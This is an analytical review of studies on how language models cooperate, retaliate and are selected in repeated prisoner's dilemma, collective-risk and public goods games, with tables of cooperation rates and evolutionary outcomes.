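So far the problem has mostly been that dispositions change too easily, but *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found models that kept cooperating when they had good reason to stop. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everyone loses all their savings with probability p. The group does best to contribute nothing when p is below one half, and to contribute exactly 120 units when p is above one half.

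When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at every positive risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, where contributing only reduces a player's own payoff and helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues then told the models, in neutral language, that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives average contributions per player:

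| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, goal stated | p = 0.1, goal stated | p = 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral language alone made little difference, so the stated goal stopped most of the contributions at zero risk. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. A very cautious player might reasonably contribute its share to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything, but caution can't explain contributing when there is no risk.

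In separate questions, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which of two plans would pay more at a given risk, and they changed their answer when the risk changed. Their contributions in the game stayed almost the same, so misunderstanding the game doesn't by itself explain their behavior. Asking a model for the best strategy therefore doesn't reveal which strategy it will play.

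The models responded to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five scripted players, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while risk explained at most 5%. But the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all of those the best choice was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway. With partners who never contributed, Qwen and Grok each put in more than 11 units per game after the target was out of reach, while the other three models put in 0.2 or less.

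A disposition that works among copies of the same model can also fail when one partner is different. Six copies of Gemini reached the target every time by contributing exactly 2 units each per round. Qwen usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When Qwen replaced one of the six copies, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini copies contributed only their exact share and so didn't make up for the shortfall. Groups of Claude Haiku contributed slightly more than their share, so they could make up for it.

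### Which parts are fixed in the sense the theory needs

A language model with frozen weights, prompt and settings is formally a fixed strategy, because each history gives a definite probability of cooperating. But unlike a coded rule, which takes only the moves as input, the model also takes in all the text around them. The fixed strategy is therefore the combination of model, instructions and history format, and a developer who rewrites the persona or lengthens the history may unintentionally create a new one.

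When Pal and colleagues gave models no instruction to compete or cooperate, the models almost always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. This consistent behavior is the least informative part of their disposition, because rules as different as ALLC and Grim also produce it. The models' responses to defection varied much more and changed with the stopping probability, the number of rounds shown and the wording of the prompt.

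The theory can still help with a frozen combination if the model sees only one or two past rounds. A developer can prompt the model with every possible history in the exact format it will see in play, estimate how likely it is to cooperate after each one, and calculate how it would fare, as with any memory-one or memory-two rule. With 80 past rounds there are about 10⁴⁸ possible histories, so testing can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out. If an agent needs a guarantee against exploitation, it is safer to have code choose the moves and the language model carry them out.

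## Hand-coded rules and language models in the same tournaments

An agent that follows hand-coded rules may meet language models that choose each move as they go and can adapt within a match. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put both kinds of player into the same evolving populations in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*.

Their standard tournament had 24 players: two copies each of ten coded rules and two language models. TFT, GTFT with q = 0.1, Grim, WSLS and Gradual start by cooperating and continue as long as their partner does. Gradual punishes each defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, then cooperates twice. The other five rules are suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), a random player, an alternating player, Prober and a Bayesian rule. Prober defects in the second round as a test. The Bayesian rule estimates which of TFT, Grim, ALLC and ALLD its opponent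 is most likely to be and plays the best reply to it.

In each of five phases, every player played every other player. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, and no match ran beyond 30 rounds. The prompt gave the models this probability, the payoffs, the history of the match and the goal of maximising their total score. Between phases, high-scoring types gained copies and low-scoring types lost them.

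Payne and Alloui-Cros used an older pair of models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and a newer pair (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The table shows how many copies of each type were left in the last phase, from a starting number of two:

| Type | Older models, 10% | Older models, 25% | Newer models, 10% | Newer models, 25% | Newer models, 75% | Newer models, 10%, random players re-injected |
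|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **GTFT** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Grim** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **WSLS** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Gradual** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Bayesian** | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **STFT** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **Gemini** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| **OpenAI model** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Alternating, random and Prober** | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

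All five cooperative rules survived every tournament in which the game continued after each round with probability 0.9 or 0.75. This agrees with the theory, since TFT needs a probability of at least two thirds to resist invasion.

### Survival under a coarse selection rule

However, a type could easily keep two copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros set each type's number of copies for the next phase by dividing its score per move by the average across types, squaring the result, multiplying by its current number of copies and rounding. A type with two copies therefore kept both if its score was between 13% below the average and 12% above it. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, no type gained or lost a copy, including the random player. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium, but rounding explains it just as well.

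The same procedure exaggerates success, because the highest scorer took all the places that rounding left empty. This helps explain how the Bayesian rule grew from two copies to seven in the 10% tournament. The alternating player, the random player, Prober and STFT lost six places between them. The Bayesian rule took five of these and GPT-4o mini took one. None of the Bayesian rule's gains came from TFT, GTFT or Grim, because its best reply to a retaliator in a long game is to cooperate.

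GTFT got its best result, doubling to four copies, in the tournament where Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player back into the population in each phase. This is weak evidence that noise rewards forgiveness, because GTFT reached four copies before the last phase, and until then the population contained no more random players than in the ordinary 10% tournament. The two tournaments are closer to repeats of each other, and their differences suggest how much chance affects the results (seven Bayesian and two GTFT copies in the ordinary one, four of each in the other).

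Direct calculation also gives GTFT almost no advantage over TFT in this field. In a match with a 10% chance of ending after each round, forgiving one defection in ten has these effects on GTFT's expected total:

| Opponent | GTFT's gain or loss compared with TFT |
|---|---|
| **STFT** | +1.2 |
| **Prober** | +0.8 |
| **Random player** | −0.7 |
| **Alternating player** | −0.9 |

The two rules play identically against the other coded cooperators, because nobody defects. Chance variation in match length could easily outweigh the small differences between the two rules. Selection used each type's total score divided by its total moves, so a type did better if its longest matches happened to be with cooperators.

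Payne and Alloui-Cros's population table shows that TFT and Grim each kept two copies in this tournament and that Gradual and WSLS each rose to three, although they write that the deterministic reciprocators died out. They report that both language models forgave more when random players kept returning. GPT-4o mini cooperated after 23% of the rounds in which an opponent had exploited it, up from 16%, and Gemini after 11%, up from 3%. Each tournament was run only once, and both had nearly the same number of random players, so it is hard to know whether the returning players caused the increase.

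None of the tournaments flipped moves, so neither TFT's main weakness nor GTFT's main benefit appeared. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) does flip 10% of moves, but its language models write their strategies before play begins, so each match is between two pieces of code.

### When the game is almost certain to end

Each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so the average match lasted 1.3 rounds. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves, and it grew from two copies to four, eight and then seventeen, and ended with sixteen. TFT and GTFT had disappeared by the third phase and Grim by the fourth. The only other survivor was STFT, which plays exactly like ALLD against a defector.

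The cooperative rules failed because the matches were so short, and forgiveness had little to do with it. With a continuation probability of 0.25, two TFT players earn an expected total of 4 each, while ALLD earns 5.33 against TFT. No reciprocal rule can deter defection in so short a game, because the match usually ends before the rule can retaliate.

GPT-4o mini died out in the same way. It cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, compared with 87.1% when the chance of ending was 25%. It wasn't an unconditional cooperator, since it retaliated after most of the defections it could answer. Its average score of 2.17 per move was close to Gemini's 2.21, but this average covers only the first two phases, when many cooperators were still playing.

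The two models' written explanations suggest why they diverged. About 94% of Gemini's sampled explanations mentioned the length of the game, compared with about 76% of GPT-4o mini's. In one of the rare cases where Gemini cooperated in the shortest game, it had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average. A coded rule could avoid this kind of error by taking the continuation probability as an input and cooperating only when that probability is high enough for retaliation to work.

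### What the models could learn about a fixed rule

The models sometimes identified the rule they faced. In one match, Gemini recognized that its opponent had alternated between cooperating and defecting for seven moves, whatever Gemini did, and concluded that it should defect in every round. A language model that recognizes such a rule has good reason to exploit it, because defecting doesn't change the rule's next move.

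Gemini tended to exploit too much against strategies that retaliate. One of these, Grim, stops cooperating for the rest of a match after a single defection. The newer Gemini cooperated in 70% of its moves against Grim in the 10% tournament and averaged 21.9 points per match, when steady cooperation would have earned about 29.

The models had little chance to learn how a rule behaved, though, because they saw only the history of their current match. Even the longest games averaged only about ten rounds, far too few to measure GTFT's generosity, which takes about 200 test defections. The tournaments therefore test fixed rules against opponents that must guess a rule's behavior from a few rounds. An opponent that studied a rule over many matches could do much better.

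A seventh tournament shows how a rule that is open to exploitation can escape it in some populations. The players were four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian rule and the random player, and matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Claude was by far the most forgiving. It cooperated after 63% of the rounds in which its opponent had exploited it, and after 40% of the rounds in which both had defected. If Claude cooperated in the first round and then kept to those rates, ALLD would average about 3.3 points a round against it, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

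Claude nevertheless finished with five copies, while GPT-4o mini fell to three, even though ALLD would average only about 2.4 against it. The population contained no persistent defector to exploit Claude. Gemini cooperated in 92.5% of its moves, and the Bayesian rule hardly ever defected after mutual cooperation, so it rarely tested how much defection an opponent would tolerate. An owner who judged Claude's strategy by its survival here would miss its weakness against persistent defectors.

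None of the seven tournaments included ALLC, ALLD or contrite tit-for-tat, so Payne and Alloui-Cros provide no direct evidence on whether unconditional cooperation or contrition survives among language models.

### Opponents that switch rules in the middle of a match

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested language models against a much larger field of 240 coded strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pair played 20 matches. Singh and colleagues report that the models matched or beat the best coded rules and generally settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative opponents.

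The ranking is hard to assess because the paper's main text does not name the models or give their positions in the field, and because success is measured partly by the number of wins. TFT can never win a match, however high its total score, so counting wins favours players that exploit others over players that cooperate well.

Singh and colleagues also replaced one coded opponent with another mid-match. When a defecting opponent replaced a cooperative one, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. When the replacement was a more competitive opponent that mixed both moves, cooperation swung up and down by about 5% before settling. A model loses points if it goes back to cooperating while its opponent keeps defecting, so the recovery after the first kind of switch doesn't show that the model adapted well.

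The comparison with people has further problems. According to the results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover from a switch and ten human participants took 5.4, but the introduction describes the models as slower than people. The table also lists the model's average payoff against fixed opponents as 4.25 and its cooperation rate as 81.4%, but with the payoffs used, a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 a round. The experiment addresses a useful question about adaptation, but one that can't be answered with these numbers.

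### Whether newer models exploit a fixed cooperator

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The coded opponents in the prisoner's dilemma included ALLC, ALLD, TFT, Grim and GTFT with q = 0.1. Affonso told the models in the prompt that they would play ten rounds.

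The most direct test of exploitation is the standard prisoner's dilemma against ALLC, which always cooperates. Anthropic's larger models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, cooperated with it in every round, although defecting would have earned them 5 points a round instead of 3. They cooperated far less with ALLD, which always defects, so they were responding to how their opponent played. These results are encouraging, but each model played only one ten-round match against each coded rule.

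GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash defected most of the time against every kind of opponent. Over ten rounds, constant defection earns 50 points against an opponent that always cooperates (ALLC) but only 14 against tit-for-tat (TFT). Retaliation therefore limited how much these models could gain by defecting, but it did not lead them to cooperate.

A third group exploited cooperators only at the end:

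| Model | Cooperation in all cooperation games | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
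| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

A rule that cooperates in the last round can't retaliate if its opponent defects in that round. If the opponent defected after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, TFT or Grim would finish with 27 points and the opponent with 32. The loss is small, and a developer can avoid this weakness by leaving the number of rounds open. A known ending also makes the low scores harder to interpret, since theory predicts that self-interested players in such a game will always defect. GPT-5 Nano might cooperate more if it didn't know when the game would end.

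Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to Grim because they almost never cooperated right after a defection. But TFT never does either. The two rules differ in what they do once the opponent has returned to cooperation, and the rates in the table mix those cases with unbroken cooperation. If a fixed rule defects by mistake, it can restore cooperation with a model that plays like TFT by accepting one retaliation, but it can't restore cooperation with a model that plays like Grim.

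More recent models also missed easy gains in the group game that Huynh and colleagues used, where players lose their savings if a shared pool falls short of its target. In some games, a language model played with five scripted partners who each contributed the maximum of 4 units every round. The partners reached the target by themselves in the sixth round, so the model's best choice was to contribute nothing and keep all 40 of its units. None of the five models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did so. This seems to reflect poor adaptation rather than restraint, because none of them consistently withheld contributions from partners who gave nothing either. A fixed cooperator was fairly safe with these models mainly for that reason, and a later version that adapted better might exploit it.

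### Developers and model generations

Among the smaller models that Affonso tested, cooperation fell at OpenAI from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. But it rose at Google from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The larger models don't follow these trends. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 only 23.0%, and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, well below Gemini 3 Pro. So a model's developer, or even its previous version, is a poor guide to how it will treat a cooperator.

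Size may be a somewhat better guide within one generation. *LLMs play prisoner's dilemma* reports on a benchmark of about 10,000 repeated games among more than 100 language models. Larger models defected less than smaller ones in the same series. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano fits this pattern.

Anthropic's models seem to fit this pattern too, with Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperating 39.8% of the time and the larger models 69.0% to 71.5%. But the larger models played only coded rules, while Haiku also played other language models, many of which defected. Haiku's opponents had cooperated in about 50% of the preceding rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6's in about 72%. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each type of move as it actually did, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, closing nearly half of the gap between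 them. This estimate is rough because some of Haiku's opponents defected in response to Haiku's own defections.

The models at the two ends of the 1.5% to 71.5% range that Affonso reports also faced different opponents, since one played everyone and the other played only coded rules. The gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 is too large for this to explain, because Nano cooperated after only 2.1% of its opponents' cooperative moves. For models with closer results, the ranking could change if they faced different opponents.

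A language model's cooperation rate could also change with the wording of the game. Ye and colleagues described the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma in standard, moral and risk-related terms. Cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 varied by up to 19.3 percentage points between these descriptions, compared with 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A rule chosen because it did well against one model under one prompt may therefore face an opponent that behaves rather differently in use. TFT has an advantage here because it responds to the opponent's moves and doesn't need a forecast of how often the opponent will cooperate.

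### Selection within one group and across many

Whether a cooperator survives also depends on which players it is compared with. Huynh and colleagues measured what each pair of models earned when they shared a six-player group, then used these payoffs to simulate populations in which agents tended to copy higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached their target less often. In a population of 30 meeting in random groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

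Everyone in a group faces the same risk, so the member that contributes less has the higher expected payoff unless the whole group is certain to lose everything. If one player gives 18 units and another gives 20, the first ends up 2 units ahead when the group reaches its target. With only one group, selection depends entirely on this advantage, but with many groups, fair contributors also benefit from being in groups that succeed more often. At high risk, that benefit can outweigh what they lose to a member that contributes less. TFT won Axelrod's tournaments in much the same way.

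## Selection among strategies written by language models

When a language model writes a strategy in advance and code plays it, researchers can run thousands of matches with little compute and apply selection to the results. Willis and colleagues did this in 2025 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral).

Twelve players then played one another in tournaments, with matches of 1,000 rounds. Each player had a fixed attitude but drew one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random before every match. After each tournament, a Moran process replaced one player, until all 12 had the same attitude. In the noisy version, every move had a 10% chance of flipping.

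The runs started with either four players of each attitude, or eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude. If attitude had no effect on payoffs, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so aggressive players would take over in 33% of the balanced runs and 67% of the others. Selection favours aggression only where aggressive players take over more often than this.

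The models wrote strategies in response to three kinds of prompt. "Default" described the game directly. "Refine" had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategy. "Prose" presented the dilemma as a real situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, before asking for rules for the game.

### How the written strategies coped with flipped moves

The table shows what cooperative strategies earned per round from one another:

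| Prompt | GPT-4o, no flips | GPT-4o, 10% flips | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no flips | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| **Refine** | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| **Prose** | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

At the same error rate, the self-play payoffs of the standard rules are 2.25 for TFT, 2.60 for WSLS, 2.74 for GTFT with q = 1/3 and 2.89 for ALLC. GPT-4o's strategies therefore did about as well as WSLS, and under the Prose prompt they did about as well as GTFT. Claude's Default strategies, at 2.07, did worse than TFT, which earns the same as two players who toss a coin for every move. If the two players always intended the same move, a payoff of 2.07 means that both were trying to defect in about half the rounds.

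The comparison is a little unfair to the written strategies, because the standard rules face copies of themselves, while each written strategy mostly faced other strategies. Two rules that each recover well with a copy can fail to recover when paired with each other, as CTFT and WSLS do. Claude's strategies also often compared the players' running totals. After a slip, the victim is 5 points behind, and a rule that defects until the totals are level would prolong the retaliation. That may explain part of the loss, but Willis and colleagues did not test it.

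### Why noise helped aggressive players

In all six combinations of model and prompt, flipped moves raised the share of balanced runs that ended with only aggressive players. The rise was largest for Claude's Refine strategies, from 16% to 37%. For GPT-4o's Default strategies, the share rose only from 14% to 16%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 runs.

Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make aggression harder to recognise. A player that breaks a run of cooperation is clearly trying to exploit its opponent if errors are impossible, but otherwise the break might be an accident, so the opponent has less reason to retaliate. Their payoff figures give this explanation only limited support. With errors, aggressive strategies' payoffs against cooperative ones rose clearly only under the Prose prompt, by about 0.2 a round. Under the Default and Refine prompts, they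 rose by at most 0.08 a round and sometimes fell.

Flips had a bigger effect on what the cooperators earned from each other. In a balanced population using Claude's Default strategies, flips lowered a cooperative player's average from about 2.41 a round to 1.87 and raised an aggressive player's only from 1.47 to 1.51, so the cooperative players lost most of their lead.

Chance has more influence on which players take over when the gap in scores is smaller. Direct calculation shows that if the other players always scored 50% more than the aggressive ones, the aggressive players would take over in 3% of balanced runs and 19% of runs in which they started as the majority. If the others scored only 5% more, these figures would be 27% and 60%, close to the aggressive players' starting shares. Aggressive takeovers can therefore become more common even when aggression is still the worse strategy.

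The same calculation can show which known rules would hold out best. Suppose that some of the 12 players always defect and all the others use a single rule:

| Rule facing ALLD | Self-play payoff, 10% flips | ALLD takes over from 4 of 12: no flips | 10% flips | ALLD takes over from 8 of 12: no flips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CTFT** | 2.81 | 1% | 9% | 20% | 43% |
| **TFT** | 2.25 | 1% | 17% | 20% | 54% |
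| **GTFT (q = 0.2)** | 2.65 | 12% | 31% | 51% | 71% |
| **GTFT (q = 1/3)** | 2.74 | 32% | 46% | 75% | 83% |
| **WSLS** | 2.60 | 61% | 64% | 93% | 92% |

A high self-play payoff isn't enough when a third of the population defects. GTFT with q = 1/3 earns far more than TFT among its own copies, but this matters less than the 2.54 a round it gives each defector, compared with TFT's 1.60. CTFT does best because it cooperates well with its copies and punishes defectors almost as hard as TFT does. CTFT's advantage would disappear if the errors were misreadings.

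A developer who asks a model for a strategy that tolerates noise could therefore get one that does well when tested against itself but badly among defectors.

### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), using 500 runs per condition. Four models and three prompts gave 12 combinations. The table shows how often aggressive players took over in some of them:

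| | Balanced, no flips | Balanced, 10% flips | Aggressive majority, no flips | Aggressive majority, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting share** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine** | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose** | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini, Default** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
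| **Average of all 12** | 13% | 29% | 42% | 65% |

Noise made aggressive takeovers more common in all 12 balanced cases. When runs started with an aggressive majority and included noise, 52% to 77% of them ended aggressive. On average, though, the noisy results were close to the starting shares, so selection mostly neither opposed aggression nor favoured it. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose aggressive strategies finished above their starting share in both noisy conditions under the Prose prompt, by more than chance would explain.

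The study's text reports two combinations above 67% in the hardest condition, but its table lists three, at 77%, 73% and 70%. The 70% result is low enough that it could be due to chance.

### What the labels hide

Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperative strategies were the most common winners in 10 of the 12 balanced cases without noise. This is weak evidence that cooperation helped, because the neutral strategies were almost as cooperative. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's Default prompt, for example, both kinds always cooperated with each other and cooperated with aggressive players 8.8% of the time. When two types play alike, chance decides which takes over. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Default runs ended cooperative 49% of the time and neutral 49%. GPT-5.4 Mini's Refine strategies were an exception. Cooperative and neutral players earned noticeably different payoffs, and cooperative players won 70% of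 runs while neutral players won 26%.

Strategies labelled "aggressive" can also behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Default aggressive strategies earned 1.00 a round against one another, the payoff for constant mutual defection. After the model criticised and rewrote them, they earned 2.43. The rewritten strategies took over more often, but a population of them would also earn much more. Zúñiga Bolívar and the earlier study both warn that self-critique makes aggressive strategies more competitive, but at least for Claude, much of this improvement came from cooperating more.

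The choice of prompt seems to matter at least as much as the provider, which was the strongest correlate of the outcome in the study. When aggressive players started with a majority and no moves flipped, changing the prompt raised Claude's takeover rate from 12% to 59%, while the four models' rates under the Default prompt ranged only from 12% to 36%.

Each model also turned its own strategies into code, so a difference between models may reflect programming skill as well as disposition. Each model wrote only one set of strategies per condition. The 500 runs repeat only the selection, so they can't measure how much another set from the same model would differ.

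### Chinese models and a common translator

To remove the programming confound, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate every strategy into code. The strategies came from four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. In balanced Default runs without flips, aggressive takeovers ranged from 1% for Qwen to 9% for DeepSeek, and four of the six pairwise differences between models were statistically significant.

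Noise had a similar effect to that in the other study. Across the 12 combinations, it raised the average takeover rate from about 13% to 35% in balanced populations and from 42% to 68% in those with an aggressive majority. In the hardest condition, the rate ranged from 55% to 80%.

Qwen's Default strategies changed the most. Without flips, aggressive players took over in 1% of balanced runs and 19% of runs they began as the majority. TFT would do almost exactly as well against ALLD, and Qwen's aggressive strategies, like ALLD, never cooperated. With flips, these figures rose to 44% and 77%, between the results for the two versions of GTFT above. The models wrote separate strategies for the noisy matches, so Qwen's cooperative ones may have forgiven too much. This is a guess, because the study doesn't give payoffs for those matches.

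To test how much the results depend on the translation, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 retranslate 8 of the 75 strategies in each set. The aggressive share changed by at most 4 percentage points, but whether cooperative or neutral outcomes were more common changed in 5 of 12 cases. The number of cases where cooperative strategies won most often rose from six to nine. Retranslating about a tenth of a model's strategies could therefore change whether they seem to evolve to be "cooperative" or "neutral".

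### When players can read each other's code

In all these experiments, a strategy's only information about its opponent is the opponent's moves. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 definition of program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

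Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round. Suppose each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If one player switched to a different program, the other's program would defect. The rule is brittle, because renaming a variable would end cooperation. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since players can submit programs that ignore the other's code and always defect.

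In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the language model Kimi K2 write such programs for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent wrote ten programs, and before writing each new one it saw the opponent's previous program and the results. Some agents simply maximised their payoff, some did so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and some had instructions to deceive where that helped.

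The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and most settled on variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves. People had a similar result in a 2013 open-source tournament, where program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026).

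Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied replicator dynamics to the agents' average payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so which survived depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, payoff maximisers always took over. To cooperate there, a program must handle positions and timing, and there is no standard rule like TFT to copy.

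Language models can read strategic code fairly well. In a separate test of 239 programs, the best model correctly predicted for 88% of them whether they would cooperate with ALLC in all ten rounds. But this test doesn't distinguish between ALLC, TFT and Grim, which all always cooperate with ALLC. To tell whether it can safely exploit a program, or whether the program will forgive a slip, an agent needs to predict how the program responds to defection, which is harder.

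### Why retaliation weakens in groups

In a two-player game, a player knows who defected, and its retaliation affects only that player. In a group, withholding cooperation also hurts everyone who cooperated. This quickly weakens reciprocity in the public goods game. In the version that Willis and colleagues used in 2026, each of n players either keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions are doubled and divided equally among all players, so everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

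In a group of n players, a contributor gets back 2/n of its own unit, so it gains 1 − 2/n by keeping it instead. If another player retaliates by withholding one unit, the defector loses only 2/n. Therefore, n/2 − 1 players must each withhold for one round to cancel the gain from a single defection, which means one player in a group of 4, 31 in a group of 64 and 127 in a group of 256. These retaliating players also impose the same loss on every player who had contributed.

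Errors make the problem worse. If each player makes an error 1% of the time, everyone in a group of 4 makes the intended move in 96% of rounds. This falls to 53% in a group of 64 and 8% in a group of 256. A rule that contributes only after everyone else has contributed would soon stop contributing in a large group. A rule that tolerates a few defections keeps contributing longer, but a free-rider's deliberate defections can then be mistaken for errors.

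Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, measure how many cooperative strategies can resist invasion by every non-cooperative mutant. Adding players weakens the effect of punishment and leaves fewer such strategies. Remembering more rounds increases their number, especially in small groups. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* also finds that group size is critical, with small groups behaving much like pairs. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* discusses the added difficulty of defining reciprocity when a player has several opponents who made different moves.

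### Hundreds of agents sharing a resource

Willis and colleagues (2026) tested strategies for group games that Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini had written. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one, then translated them into code. Every game lasted 20 rounds. The agents were anonymous, couldn't communicate, and saw only how many others had cooperated in each round.

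Besides the public goods game, Willis and colleagues used a threshold game, in which everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed, and a common resource game, in which the resource shrank if too many players took a large share. They measured welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total payoff) to 100% (the best).

For the public goods game, the strategy closest to the average of each set was published. Claude's typical collective strategy contributes in the first round and then whenever at least half of the other players contributed in the previous round. Below that level, it contributes at random, with a probability that falls in steps from 70% to 25%. In a group of 64, 31 players could free-ride on 33 users of this strategy without triggering retaliation. The free-riders would earn 2.03 a round, while the contributors would earn 1.03, barely more than they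 would if nobody contributed.

Groups of 4 to 256 strategies written by the same model did worse as the share of selfish strategies rose, but how quickly depended on the model. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when collective strategies fell to around 40% of the group. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was selfish, because many of its selfish strategies started by cooperating. In the common resource game, however, a group of 64 collective Gemini strategies reached only 50% of the possible welfare, while Claude's and GPT's collective groups did well at every size. A test with four agents therefore doesn't show how the same strategies will perform with 64.

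Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who compared their payoffs with those of random peers. A user copied the peer's model and attitude with a probability that rose with the difference in payoff, and rare mutations changed one or the other. These were the averages at the end of 2,000 generations:

| | Public goods | Threshold | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective users, groups of 4** | 40% | 18% | 56% |
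| **Collective users, groups of 64** | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| **Welfare, groups of 4** | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| **Welfare, groups of 64** | 4% | 23% | 15% |

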